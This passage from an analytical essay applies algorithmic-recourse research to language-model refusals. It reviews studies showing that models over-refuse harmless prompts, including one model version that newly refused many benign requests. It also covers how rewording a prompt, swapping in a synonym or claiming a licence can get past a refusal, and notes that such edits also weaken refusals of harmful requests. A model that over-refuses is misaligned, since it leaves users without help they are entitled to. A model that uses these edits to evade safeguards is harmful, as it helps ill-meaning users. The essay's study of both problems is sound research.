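The smallest changes almost never worked on all 50 new networks, even though they had worked on 12 similar ones. This result exaggerates the danger of a single update, because a change counted as a failure if even one of the 50 networks rejected it. If a change had an independent 95% chance of working on each network, it would work on all 50 only 8% of the time. The two methods can still be usefully compared, since both were tested the same way. A wider margin helped greatly on three of the datasets but only a little on German credit.

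### Robust recourse and its price

Robust recourse is advice chosen so that it stays valid after an update. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed the first method for finding it, called ROAR. To find a change x″ for a person x, ROAR solves

minimise over x″ the largest value over δ ∈ Δ of ℓ(M_δ(x″), 1) + λc(x, x″)

Here Δ is a set of possible small changes to the model's weights, M_δ is the model after the change δ, ℓ penalises advice that doesn't lead to approval, and c is the effort required of the person. The algorithm repeatedly finds the weight change that most damages the current advice, then adjusts the advice to withstand it. It first replaces a complex model with a linear approximation around the person's data. Upadhyay and colleagues report robustness of 67–100% on lending and education data. They also prove an upper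 limit on the extra effort, which depends on how large a model change the advice has to withstand.

ROAR protects against every small change in the weights, including changes that would make the model worse and that no bank would adopt. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, protect only against equally good models. Let θ̂ be the weights of the current linear model. Near θ̂, the weights that raise the model's training error by at most ε form approximately an ellipsoid. A change x′ is valid for every model in it if

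θ̂ᵀx′ − √(2ε x′ᵀH⁻¹x′) ≥ t

where t is the score needed for approval and the matrix H measures how quickly the error grows as the weights move away from θ̂. The first term is the current model's score and the second is the margin required for safety. The required margin is larger where the training data say little about the right weights, because equally good models can disagree more there.

A larger ε protects against more models, but Turbal and colleagues prove that it also moves the advice further from the person's actual situation. Their experiments on diabetes data show the same trade-off. ROAR's advice still worked on every retrained network in 86% of cases, at an average distance of 1.86, while ElliCE's did so in 98%, at an average distance of 2.15. When the researchers deliberately perturbed the network's weights, ROAR's success rate fell to 31%, while ElliCE's stayed at 98% because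 it recommended larger changes, with an average distance of 3.22.

Some people cannot make the larger change needed to satisfy updated models too. Jabbari tested 24 linear models of German credit data with a fixed limit on the size of the change. On average, a model could be satisfied within that limit in 92.5% of cases, but a single change that satisfied all 24 existed in only 57.2%. Jabbari's own method succeeded in 57.1% of cases when the limit was 2 units and 99.7% when it was 5, so the failures were mostly due to the limit.

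In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh and colleagues identify another drawback of robust advice. Equally good models agree most in regions where the training data contain many approved people and few rejected ones, so robust advice steers everyone towards those regions, which usually reflect how the majority lives. In hiring, for example, it may favour a formal degree over self-teaching. Across 36 datasets from fairness research, advice that survived updates more often also tended to burden demographic groups more unequally.

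They argue that the model's owner should share the burden. Developers usually train several candidate models before choosing one, so a bank could choose a candidate that honours the advice it has already given. If a random candidate would approve a particular person with probability p, at least one of k independent candidates would do so with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For advice that ends exactly on the boundary, p is about 50%, and choosing from three candidates raises the chance that the advice stays valid to 87.5%. This guarantee covers one applicant at a time, but a bank deploys one model for everyone, and a candidate that keeps one applicant's advice valid may invalidate another's. In the experiments, choosing the candidate that kept the most advice valid improved validity, but not always to 100%. The guarantee also applies only at the bank that gave the advice, whereas robust advice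 may help the applicant at other banks too.

Both remedies have an equivalent for refusals. The warehouse manager can replace both "poison" and "bodies", which lowers the refusal probability to 15% in the invented figures. That leaves a margin of 35 points, compared with 10 for "bait" alone, and requires changing one more word. A robust change is therefore much easier to make to a prompt than to a loan application. A developer could also keep a list of edits it has recommended to users and test them on each candidate version before release.

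### When the best advice changes direction

An update can also make the best advice jump from one option to another. A theorem by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) shows why no method can always avoid this. It concerns attributions, which give each input feature a number. A positive number can be read as advice to increase the feature, and a negative one as advice to reduce it. Ideally, following the advice would lead to approval whenever approval is within reach, and people in nearly identical situations would get nearly identical advice. No attribution method can achieve both for every model.

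Suppose a bank approves loans of up to £9,000 under one scheme and loans of at least £11,000 under another, and rejects everything in between. An applicant can change the amount she asks for by at most £1,000. She can get a loan only by asking for less if her request is £9,900, and only by asking for more if it is £10,100. If the recommended change varies continuously with the amount she requests, it must be zero at exactly £10,000. There the advice is to change nothing, even though a £1,000 change in either direction would get her the loan.

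A small update has the same effect as a small change in the applicant's situation. If the bank lowers both limits by £200, the applicant who asked for £9,900 can no longer reach the lower scheme and should ask for more instead of less.

Turbal and colleagues prove that ElliCE's advice does vary continuously for linear models. The results are compatible, because a linear model has a single approved region with a flat edge, so the nearest approved point never jumps. The jump in the example happens because there are two separate approved regions, and language models probably have many. Prompts are not continuous, so the theorem does not literally apply to them, but an update could similarly make the licence sentence work and "bait" fail.

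### Three versions of Claude Opus

The best evidence on how updates affect refusals comes from *RefusalBench*, which tested 19 models in May 2026. It contains 47 triples of protein-design prompts that set the same task but name different target proteins. The benign target is a harmless human protein, the borderline one comes from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use one is a toxin or comes from an organism under special legal control. The researchers ran each prompt five times on each model at a temperature of 0.7, with the same short system prompt, and a panel of other models labelled the replies.

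One study included three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus to see whether refusals changed between versions. It measured how well each model separates the levels of risk by subtracting the model's refusal rate on benign prompts from its refusal rate on dual-use prompts. A perfect score is 1, which means the model refused every dual-use prompt and no benign ones.

| Result | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
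|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, benign prompts | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Refusals, borderline prompts | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Refusals, dual-use prompts | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Separation of risk levels | 0.671 | 0.667 | 0.234 |

Refusals barely changed between 4.5 and 4.6. Of 703 matched runs, three switched from an answer to a refusal and three switched the other way, and the majority outcome stayed the same for every prompt. Opus 4.7 then refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had usually answered, and answered none that 4.6 had usually refused. Of these new refusals, 21 were on benign prompts. The older versions already refused every dual-use prompt, so the extra caution increased over-refusal without improving how the model handled the most dangerous requests.

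These figures also show counterfactual explanations failing, though the researchers did not present them that way. In the 21 triples with a newly refused benign prompt, replacing the toxin or pathogen protein with a human one was enough to get an answer from Opus 4.6 but not from Opus 4.7. Judging by the refusal rates, the replacement had worked in about 31 of the 47 triples with Opus 4.6, so a single update broke roughly two thirds of these explanations. The replacements are not minimal edits, since the prompts in a triple also differ slightly in wording, and they offer no recourse to a scientist who needs to study the toxin.

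The size and direction of the change are a problem for the margin argument. The outcome switched from an answer to a refusal in 112 runs and from a refusal to an answer in only one, so the shift was far from random noise. The 112 switches came from about 23 prompts with five runs each, which suggests that most of these prompts went from almost always answered to almost always refused. A wide margin in refusal probability would not have protected an edit against a change that large.

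An explanation may fail after an update because a filter changed, even if the model stayed the same. The researchers attribute the high refusal rates of Anthropic's models to the access path, meaning everything between the user and the reply, including any filters. Their labelling panel gave the same reason, safety policy, for 99.8% of these refusals, which suggests a few standard messages rather than case-by-case judgements. Rewording the system prompt also changed the overall refusal rates of the Anthropic models they tested by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 27–87 points for the other companies' models. This evidence is indirect, because outsiders cannot switch the filters off.

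### Drift, interfaces and fine-tuning

A newer model may refuse more or less often than its predecessor. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) sent the same 726 prompts, written to provoke harmful replies, to two generations of models from four companies. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave substantially fewer outright refusals than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Mistral's newer model gave slightly fewer than its predecessor, and Alibaba's gave more. The average direction of change therefore differs between companies and, judging by Opus 4.7, between models from the same company. Results from such prompts may not apply to over-refusal.

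The same model version can also behave differently depending on how people access it. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on its website. Through the programming interface, the same version gave a score of 25 in all 20 runs. Most researchers test through the programming interface, so an edit they find there may not work for people on the website.

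Behaviour can also change without a new version. On Grok's website, Grok 4's scores for the claim ranged from 10 to 92 in late October and early November 2025, then settled at 70–75 within two weeks. Its scores through the API stayed the same. Scarso and colleagues found no official notice of a change, only a post, shared by Elon Musk, about an update to Grok's system prompts. These were credibility scores, not refusals, but a system prompt change could affect refusals in the same way.

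They also report that refusals disappeared in later versions. The evidence is good for Claude, since Opus 4.6 gave a score on the website where Opus 4.1 had always refused. It is weaker for OpenAI's models, since GPT-5.1 Chat refused in only three of 20 runs in February 2026 and GPT-5.2 Chat in none. If both were equally likely to refuse, all three refusals would come from the older model about 12% of the time. The study also rests on a single contested claim.

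Customers can also change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open models, using only harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. For example, the original Llama 3.1 8B refused to explain how to rob a bank. A version trained on 1,600 examples of ordinary instructions and answers began to give a plan, but a version given the same amount of training on school mathematics still refused.

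Versions of the same model trained on the same data with different random seeds also differed in harmful compliance, by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. So two firms could fine-tune the same model on the same data and find that different edits to a request avoid a refusal.

The study also suggests why individual prompts respond differently. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests using the original model's internal activations, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. It still worked as well on activations from the last word of the request. But just before the reply begins, harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side in the versions with weaker refusals, some much further than others. Because this kind of update shifts prompts by different amounts, an edit can fail even if the average refusal rate hardly changes.

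This kind of update usually makes edits unnecessary, rather than ineffective, for someone trying to avoid refusals. If the fine-tuned model answers the warehouse manager's original question, the version with "bait" still gets an answer, but there is no longer a refusal for the edit to explain. Cao and colleagues used clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests, so it is still an open question how fine-tuning affects requests that only sound harmful.

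### Stable averages and unstable cases

Other evidence suggests that refusal behaviour is fairly stable. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models on four prompt sets and found that refusal rates varied less within a model family than between families. On one set, Llama 2 7B refused 6.62% of harmless prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B, two generations later, refused 8.61%. Alibaba's Qwen models had low rates throughout. With only a few generations per family, the difference between families was not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for over-refusal), but the pattern is plausible if each company keeps its approach to safety training from one release to the next.

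The overall refusal rate can stay nearly the same while the outcomes for many individual prompts change. If one version refuses a share a of the prompts and the next refuses a share b, where both are small, the share whose outcome changes can be anything from |a − b| to a + b. For the two Llama models, this range is 2% to 15%. The share is 2% if the newer model refuses everything the older one did and a little more, and 15% if the two models refuse entirely different prompts.

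A stable average does not show whether individual outcomes also stayed the same. They can, as in the comparison of Opus 4.5 and 4.6, where no prompt's majority outcome changed. But most prompts in a typical test set are far from the decision boundary, while a minimal edit often ends close to it, so many minimal edits can stop working even when results on the test set barely change.

No published study appears to follow a single minimal edit across successive versions of a language model. A researcher could do this by finding edits on one version, confirming them with fresh runs, and then running the original and edited prompts repeatedly on the next version. The researcher would also need to record each edit's margin. If edits with narrow margins failed more often, users could protect themselves by making slightly larger changes. But the change in Opus 4.7 suggests that wide margins can make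 no difference, and in that case users would have to retest their edits after every update.

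## Changing the prompt and changing the facts

Even an edit that works on every version of a model may not change the facts behind the request. If the warehouse manager gets an answer by writing "bait" instead of "poison", the rats and the plan for dealing with them are still the same. Someone who asks "why did it refuse?" may therefore be asking one of three questions, each with its own answer.

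| What someone may want to know | Rejected loan applicant | Warehouse manager |
|---|---|---|
| Which change to the input would alter the decision | A higher bank balance on the form | "bait" in place of "poison" |
| What the person can do | Earn more and save part of it | Reword the request, explain it or ask for less |
| What would change the fact that matters | Becoming better able to repay | Nothing, because the request is already harmless |

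A minimal-change explanation gives only the first of these. Early work on recourse tended to assume the other two would follow, but research on cause and effect has shown why they often don't.

### When one change brings about another

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a loan applicant with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. The bank approves a loan if

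salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000

and her total is $200,000. If she could change only one figure at a time, she would need a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise also increases their savings. A raise of s dollars adds s + 5 × 0.3s = 2.5s to her total, and $10,000 is enough. She ends up with a salary of $85,000 and savings of $28,000. This is further from her original data than the nearest counterfactual, which leaves her salary alone and adds $5,000 to her savings. Yet Karimi and colleagues calculate that the raise takes about half the effort, measuring each change against the range of that feature.

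In that case the nearest counterfactual calls for too much change. It can also call for a change that doesn't work. For a model of crop yields, the nearest counterfactual might involve moving a rice paddy uphill. But if each 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by 1°C, the predicted yield may be no better in the cooler field.

Karimi and colleagues therefore search over actions instead of altered inputs:

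minimise cost(A; x) over all feasible actions A, subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x)

Here h is the decision, x is the person's current data and x_A is their data once the action has had all its effects. Karimi and colleagues prove that the best such action never takes more effort than acting out the nearest counterfactual. In German credit data, the older method's advice for a 32-year-old man was to wait six years before reapplying. The advice from their method was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which they count as 42% less effort. The drawback is that their method requires knowing how the features affect one another. For the credit data, they assumed a diagram of causes and estimated the strength of each link from the records.

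With prompts, this problem mostly disappears if the user changes only the text. Replacing "poison" leaves the other 14 words of the warehouse request as they were, so the manager ends up with exactly the prompt that the explanation describes. The facts behind the request also stay the same. Side effects appear when the manager changes those facts. For example, if the manager decided to use traps, an honest request would have "trap" in place of "poison" and might include a new question about how often to check the traps.

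### Acceptance without improvement

Causal recourse still aims only at a different decision. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, point out that people can often change the decision without changing the fact the model is meant to predict. Their example is a hospital that uses a model to predict, partly from symptoms, whether visitors without a recent test have Covid. A visitor with a cough could take cough drops and be let in, but would be just as infectious. König and colleagues call a changed decision "acceptance" and a changed fact "improvement". Vaccination can bring about both, because it lowers the risk of infection.

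Their method looks for the cheapest action a that satisfies

P(Y = 1 after a | x) ≥ γ

where Y = 1 means that the fact is favourable, x is the person's current data, and γ is a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. The search never recommends cough drops, because a cough is an effect of the infection and treating it does nothing to the cause. Acceptance then follows if the model stays accurate for people who have taken the advice. When it approves everyone whose predicted chance exceeds t, the probability of approval is at least (γ − t)/(1 − t). For γ = 95% and t = 50%, that is 90%.

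König and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets that they had at least partly simulated, so they knew the true causes. In three of them, people could influence the decision by changing mere indicators, and advice aimed at acceptance almost never led to improvement. One model predicted programming skill from causes, such as a university degree, and from indicators, such as how often someone saves changes to code on the website GitHub. The advice from both ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse was only to work on the GitHub profile, whereas the new method's advice was to get a degree or experience. Following the new advice took more effort, but the benefit lasted longer: retrained models with similar performance usually rejected people who had followed the easier advice, but accepted those who had really improved almost as often as before.

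König and colleagues argue that an employer who guarantees acceptance for the easier changes commits itself to misjudging people. This is a good argument about loans and jobs, but it fails for over-refusals. The warehouse request is already harmless, so there is nothing to improve, and a developer who promised to answer the "bait" version would be committing to the right decision. Replacing "poison" with "bait" is gaming in the strict sense, because it changes the decision without changing the facts, but here it corrects an error. König and colleagues say that gaming is not always bad.

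For people who want to challenge a decision, they recommend a different sort of explanation that shows how the model decided, even if it offers no useful advice. Someone turned away from an event as a Covid risk might learn that a different country of origin would have lowered the prediction. The manager can likewise use "bait" as evidence for a complaint that the model reacts too strongly to a word.

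### What an edit proves

Editing a prompt is an experiment in which only the text changes, so it gives good evidence about causes. If rewording a prompt to say "bait" lowers the refusal probability, the new wording caused the drop, and we can establish this without knowing how pest control works.

If replacing a word turns a refusal into an answer, that doesn't show that the original word made the request more dangerous. People choose their words partly because of what they want to do, so the words are evidence of their purpose, as a cough is evidence of an infection. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) gives a condition for pure gaming, which is that none of the features people can alter causes the outcome. If we treat the user's intention as the outcome, every word in a prompt meets this condition.

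Unlike a symptom, a prompt also determines what the model will supply. The harm that a refusal should prevent depends on what the user intends and on how much the answer would help. Rewording a prompt cannot change the user's intention, but asking for something else changes how much the answer would help. As a rough test, an edit has changed only the wording if complete answers to the two prompts would be equally useful for every purpose, good or bad. For example, instructions for poisoning rats and for baiting them would be nearly identical.

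In contrast, *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of how to train models to refuse only certain requests, has prompt pairs in which a small edit does change the request. Both prompts in a pair name the same event or institution, but one asks for a factual explanation and the other asks the model to advocate or persuade. Changing "explain" to "defend" is as small an edit as changing "poison" to "bait", but the answers would serve different purposes. The size of an edit therefore doesn't show whether it changed the request.

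### A clarification, a licence and a narrower question

Some edits are harder to classify as improvement or gaming. The manager might write "the rats' bodies" instead of "the bodies". The bodies were always going to be those of rats, so the edit changes no facts and is not an improvement by König and colleagues' definition. But it would be odd to call it gaming, because the manager has given the model better information. This resembles correcting a mistake in a loan file, and Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would count such a correction as an appeal. *Safety for Whom?* includes many harmless prompts in which the context similarly makes the meaning clear, such as ones that use "shoot" about competitive games or "liquidate" about a company's assets.

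A clarification like this is also hard to abuse, because someone who lies about the subject of a request usually gets a less useful answer. A person trying to hide a human body could write "rats'", but the answer would then be about rats and of little use to them.

A false statement about oneself carries no such penalty. "I hold a pest-control licence" reads the same whether or not it is true, and the model cannot check. Getting a licence would be a real improvement, because it normally requires training in handling poison safely. Typing the sentence improves nothing, although a true claim does reveal something relevant. How much weight the claim deserves depends on who makes it:

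odds of harm after the claim = odds before × P(claim | harmful purpose) / P(claim | harmless purpose)

Suppose that one in 10,000 people who ask about rat poison has a harmful purpose, and that 30% of the harmless users mention a licence but only 10% of the harmful ones do. Among users who mention a licence, about one in 30,000 then has a harmful purpose. If both groups mentioned one equally often, the claim would not change the risk. Answering more freely when a user mentions a licence therefore reduces the risk only if harmful users are less likely to make the claim, either because they won't lie or because they don't think of it.

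The manager could instead ask a narrower question, such as which baits are safe to use near stored food. This does change the request, because a complete answer would cover less. If the original request had been dangerous, narrowing it could make the answer safer whatever the user intended, and this is the closest an edit can come to improvement. The gain is smaller if the user can assemble the full answer from several narrow questions. If the original request was harmless, narrowing it only makes the answer less useful, since the manager still needs to dispose of dead rats.

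If a search finds that the manager would have got an answer by asking about bait near stored food, the explanation is valid. But it may only show that the model answers a different question, so it is weak evidence about what was wrong with the original.

### One synonym in eight models

Zhang and colleagues show how much refusal can depend on wording. They took harmless prompts that a model refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no association with harm. To choose which word to replace, they deleted each word in turn and found the deletion that most reduced the activation pattern that harmful-sounding words share. Using the synonym lowered refusal by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight open models, while replacing a word that should not matter had almost no effect.

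The model that wrote the synonyms was told to preserve the meaning, but some of its edits may have changed the request. When Zhang and colleagues gave the pairs to an independent model, it judged only 61% of them to be the same request, and a second judge accepted 79%. Among the pairs that both accepted, the synonym still lowered refusal by 2 to 16 points. So wording matters by itself, though part of the larger effect probably came from edits that changed the request. No people checked the pairs, and the two judges disagreed on a fifth of the edits.

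Choosing replacements for their effect seems to make this problem worse. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues scored more than 70,000 words by how far each pushed a model's activations towards refusal, then used the scores to pick both the word to replace and its substitute. The first judge accepted only 33% of these edits as the same request. The choice of substitute also made little difference to refusal. A random harmless synonym lowered it by 4 to 24 points, and the one with the best score lowered it by only 2 to 8 points more. A user who knows which word is causing the refusal can therefore usually try any natural alternative.

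Some edits clearly changed the request. For 57 prompts, the researchers deleted the phrase that mattered most, such as "what steps" or "without getting caught", and refusal fell by 4 to 50 points. Deleting "without getting caught" removes a stated wish to avoid detection, which is some reason for a model to respond differently.

The reverse experiment, adding a word, has a similar complication. Zhang and colleagues added each of ten sexual or offensive words to the end of ordinary prompts that one model almost never refused. The refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than with neutral words. In nearly all these refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so the addition changed the request as the model interpreted it, even if a human reader would have taken the word for a slip.

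People are also poor at guessing which words will help. Zhang and colleagues chose 24 words that they expected to make refusal less likely, including words to do with authorisation, education and professional work. None of these groups lowered refusal. Mentioning a pest-control licence may therefore not help either, although a sentence about the user is a much stronger change than a single added word. The worst words also differed between models. Of the roughly 700 words in each model's worst 1%, only 60 were shared by all eight models, so advice about wording may not transfer from one model to another.

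Replacing one word also made all eight models refuse harmful prompts less often, and it made the replies slightly more harmful. Like the search for adversarial examples, the technique works whether or not the request is harmless.

### How harmless wording comes to trigger refusals

Models probably acquire this sensitivity in safety training. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, point out that harmful training examples also contain harmless wording. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video includes "can you help me" and "create a video". Training the model to refuse the whole request can link these phrases to refusal as well. Xue and colleagues call such phrases "refusal triggers".

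To test the idea, they removed the harmful part from each training request and kept the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents out of a filing cabinet legally. They then wrote three increasingly distant paraphrases. The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 declined these harmless requests after safety training. Before the training, it had refused almost nothing.

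| Harmless request | Before training | After training on refusals and ordinary answers | After training on refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training request without the harmful part | 4% | 71% | 100% |
| Close paraphrase | 3% | 71% | 100% |
| Looser paraphrase | 3% | 64% | 100% |
| Distant paraphrase | 2% | 45% | 96% |

The last column is weak evidence about the effect of particular words, because a model trained only to refuse ends up refusing almost everything. The column before it is better evidence. There, refusal fell as the wording became less similar to the training examples, even though all four versions were harmless. But the distant paraphrases were also vaguer, so similarity may not explain the whole drop.

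If triggers come from the training data, changing the data should remove them. Xue and colleagues trained the model to answer 248 harmless requests built from the triggers, instead of roughly 22,000 ordinary ones. Refusals of school mathematics problems fell from 96% to 1%, and refusals of difficult harmless prompts fell from nearly 100% to 59%. The model also became easier to misuse, as the share of harmful prompts that got past it rose from 1% to 8% on one set. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, but errors from this method are unlikely to explain differences this large.

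The wording of refusals in the training data also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* compares two ways of training Llama 3.1 8B on the same 256 safety examples. When the training refusals gave the usual apology followed by a reason, the model answered only 39% of the safe prompts in XSTest, declining, for example, to explain how to blow up a balloon. When they gave the reason without the apology, it answered 71%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test set and rose from 2% to 6% on another.

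The type of reason mattered too. The model answered 80% of the safe prompts when the reason named the specific act, such as counterfeiting money, and 66% when it referred only to "this kind of behavior". This is probably because an identical apology after every harmful request teaches the model only that the wording of those requests leads to refusal, whereas a specific reason teaches it which act to avoid.

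### Harm, topic and refusal inside the model

Models respond to more than the surface words of a prompt. Researchers can look for a "direction" in a model's activations, a pattern of numbers that goes with some property of the prompt or the reply, and then strengthen or remove it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identifies one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Strengthening the harmfulness direction makes a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while strengthening the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of harm. In a post of the same name on the forum LessWrong, the researchers add that a model may internally judge an instruction to be harmless and still refuse it.

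An over-refusal can therefore arise in at least two ways. The model may wrongly represent the warehouse manager as a murderer, or it may represent the request as harmless but refuse because of something else in the prompt. The replies could be identical, but writing "the rats' bodies" should help mainly in the first case.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, investigated what the decision to refuse depends on. The main experiment used OLMo-3, a small open model, and 42 pairs of matched requests. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the model's activations from one request in each pair to the other and measured how far the model's behaviour shifted toward its behaviour on the first request. As more of the activations representing moral content were copied, the effect on the model's moral judgements grew, but the effect on refusal levelled off at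 the effect of copying a single direction for harm. About three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral content.

So refusal in OLMo-3 depends partly on a narrow harm signal, which covers more than a list of words but much less than everything the model represents about right and wrong. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal drew on broader moral content, and the result for a Qwen model was unclear. Zhang and colleagues provide related evidence from XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts often share the word "kill". The internal pattern they had found for harmful-sounding words separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, so it must reflect context as well as the word. Despite both results, a harmful-sounding word could still set off the harm signal by mistake.

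A prompt's topic is also distinct from the reason for refusing it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 categories of prompts that call for refusal or another kind of non-compliance, including dangerous requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and requests too vague to answer. Each category had its own direction, but strengthening any of them made the model refuse more prompts of every kind, including harmless ones. The directions differed in the reason the model gave for refusing. These differences did not come from subject matter, since every category covered many topics, and politics and law appeared in all 11.

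The researchers also rewrote the prompts behind a direction so that the topic stayed the same but a different reason for refusing applied. One rewriting turned dangerous requests into requests for things the model cannot do. When the researchers strengthened the new direction in Google's Gemma 2 9B, 26 of 50 refusals cited the model's limitations, up from 6. The response to a question about human taxidermy, for example, now cited an AI's inability to perform actions in the real world instead of illegality. Three rewritings towards safety reasons added only four to seven refusals out of 50, and two others had no measurable effect.

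An auditor therefore cannot infer from a prompt's sensitive topic why a model refused. In data that Joad and colleagues collected, a model asked how to "annihilate" bed bugs replied that, as an AI, it could not give specific pest control advice, and then offered general information. If the warehouse manager got that reply, replacing "poison" might not address the reason for the refusal. An edit can also change why a model refuses without making it comply, and an auditor who records only whether the model refused would miss this.

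### When a surface cue is good evidence

A developer could reply that relying on words is reasonable because the text is often the only evidence of a user's purpose. Doctors rely on symptoms even though symptoms don't cause the disease. König and colleagues acknowledge that features people can game may also be highly predictive, so a model that ignores them may become less accurate. Showing that "poison" affects refusal therefore does not show that the model is wrong to respond to it, but the developer still has to show that the word is good evidence of harm in the context where it appears.

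Suppose a model receives a million requests about pest control, and 100 of them come from people with a harmful purpose. The table compares two cues, each present in 60 of those 100 requests.

| Cue (invented figures) | Harmful requests with the cue | Harmless requests with the cue | Chance that a request with the cue is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "poison" | 60 | about 400,000 | 0.015% |
| A stated wish to hurt someone | 60 | about 100 | 37.5% |

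Both cues catch the same number of harmful requests. Refusing on the first would turn away more than 6,600 harmless users for each harmful one, while refusing on the second would turn away fewer than two. The word "poison" might be useful evidence across all conversations but nearly useless among questions about rats, where harmless users routinely write it. The comparison therefore has to be between requests that are otherwise alike.

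To justify a refusal, a cue must do more than predict harm. The refusal also has to prevent some of that harm, which is doubtful if the same instructions are printed on the packet. No better cue should be available for similar effort. If a model already represents the warehouse request as harmless, refusing because of the word "poison" ignores better evidence that the model has. The cue also has to remain informative once people know about it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) shows that advice can undermine itself when it relies on effects of the fact in question, and the words of a prompt are such effects.

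The training experiments offer some indirect evidence. When Xue and colleagues weakened the triggers, more harmful requests succeeded, so the triggers may have provided some protection. The increase was much smaller than the fall in refusals of harmless prompts, which suggests that most of the sensitivity was unnecessary. But the test sets were fixed lists of prompts labelled harmful or harmless from their text, so they don't show how often real users send each kind or what they do with the answers. Developers are better placed to find out because they can sample real requests that contain a cue, compare them with similar requests that don't, and check both for signs of misuse, such as later messages or banned accounts.

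## What happens when users act on the explanation

A user's mention of a licence can be good evidence about them until people learn that it affects the answer. Once an explanation reaches many users, it changes what they write, and the developer may change the model in response.

### Gaming and honest clarification

Gaming changes a decision without changing the facts it is meant to reflect. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of school admissions. Pupils whose parents own many books tend to do better at school, so the number of books at home seems useful to ask about. But parents who know this counts can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it.

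Buying the books is honest and within the rules. Honesty matters more with prompts. After a refusal, a user might add that they hold a pest-control licence. This is an honest clarification if they hold one and gaming if they don't, but the model cannot distinguish the two cases.

Whether gaming is wrong is a separate question. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) notes that people usually judge it from the system operator's point of view, and cites work arguing that it can be a legitimate way for people to gain some control over decisions about them. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) avoids the word "gaming" because an applicant can follow a bank's advice in good faith and still be no more likely to repay. A manager who writes "bait" because the model suggested it is in the same position.

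### How people respond to a published rule

Hardt and colleagues describe the problem as a game with two players. One publishes a rule f, which gives each input +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). The other knows the rule, starts with an input x, and can change it to y at a cost c(x, y). This player picks the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a rejected person changes their input only if they can reach an accepted one for less than 2. The player who publishes the rule wants its decisions to be right for people's original inputs, so they must allow for these changes in advance.

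Suppose a school wants pupils from homes with at least 100 books, and families will buy up to 50 extra books to get a place. If the school asks for 100 books, every family with 50 or more gets in. If it asks for 150, families with at least 100 buy the rest and families with fewer don't, so the school admits exactly the pupils it wanted. But a family with 100 books, which already deserved a place, has to buy 50 useless ones. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls the cost to deserving people the "social burden".

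A stricter rule helps only if changes take effort, and rewording a prompt takes almost none. If everyone can reach every wording with less effort than an answer is worth to them, anyone whose request the model refuses can switch to a wording that it accepts. Under a published rule that depends only on wording, the model therefore ends up answering everyone, or no one if the rule accepts no wording. Requiring an extra sentence does not help, because typing it takes an ill-meaning user no more effort than an honest one.

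Some edits do require ill-meaning users to give up more. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily change most of a message, but removing a link to malicious software defeats its purpose. Their method was more accurate than a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimates of how hard changes would be for spammers were wrong. Similarly, someone trying to hide a human body would defeat their own purpose by writing "the rats' bodies". A developer can therefore give more weight to clarifications that change what a full answer would contain than to unverified statements about the user.

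### What the licence is worth after publication

Suppose that 60% of honest users who ask about rat poison mention a licence, compared with 5% of users who mean harm. Honest users are then 12 times as likely to mention one, so a mention is evidence of honesty. If someone publishes the finding that mentioning a licence gets an answer, and 90% of each group then mention one, a mention no longer helps to distinguish the two groups.

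The table shows the consequences for a million users, 100 of them ill-meaning, if the model answers only those who mention a licence.

| Result (invented figures) | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the evidence | 12 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Ill-meaning users who get an answer | 5 | 90 |
| Honest users refused | about 400,000 | about 100,000 |
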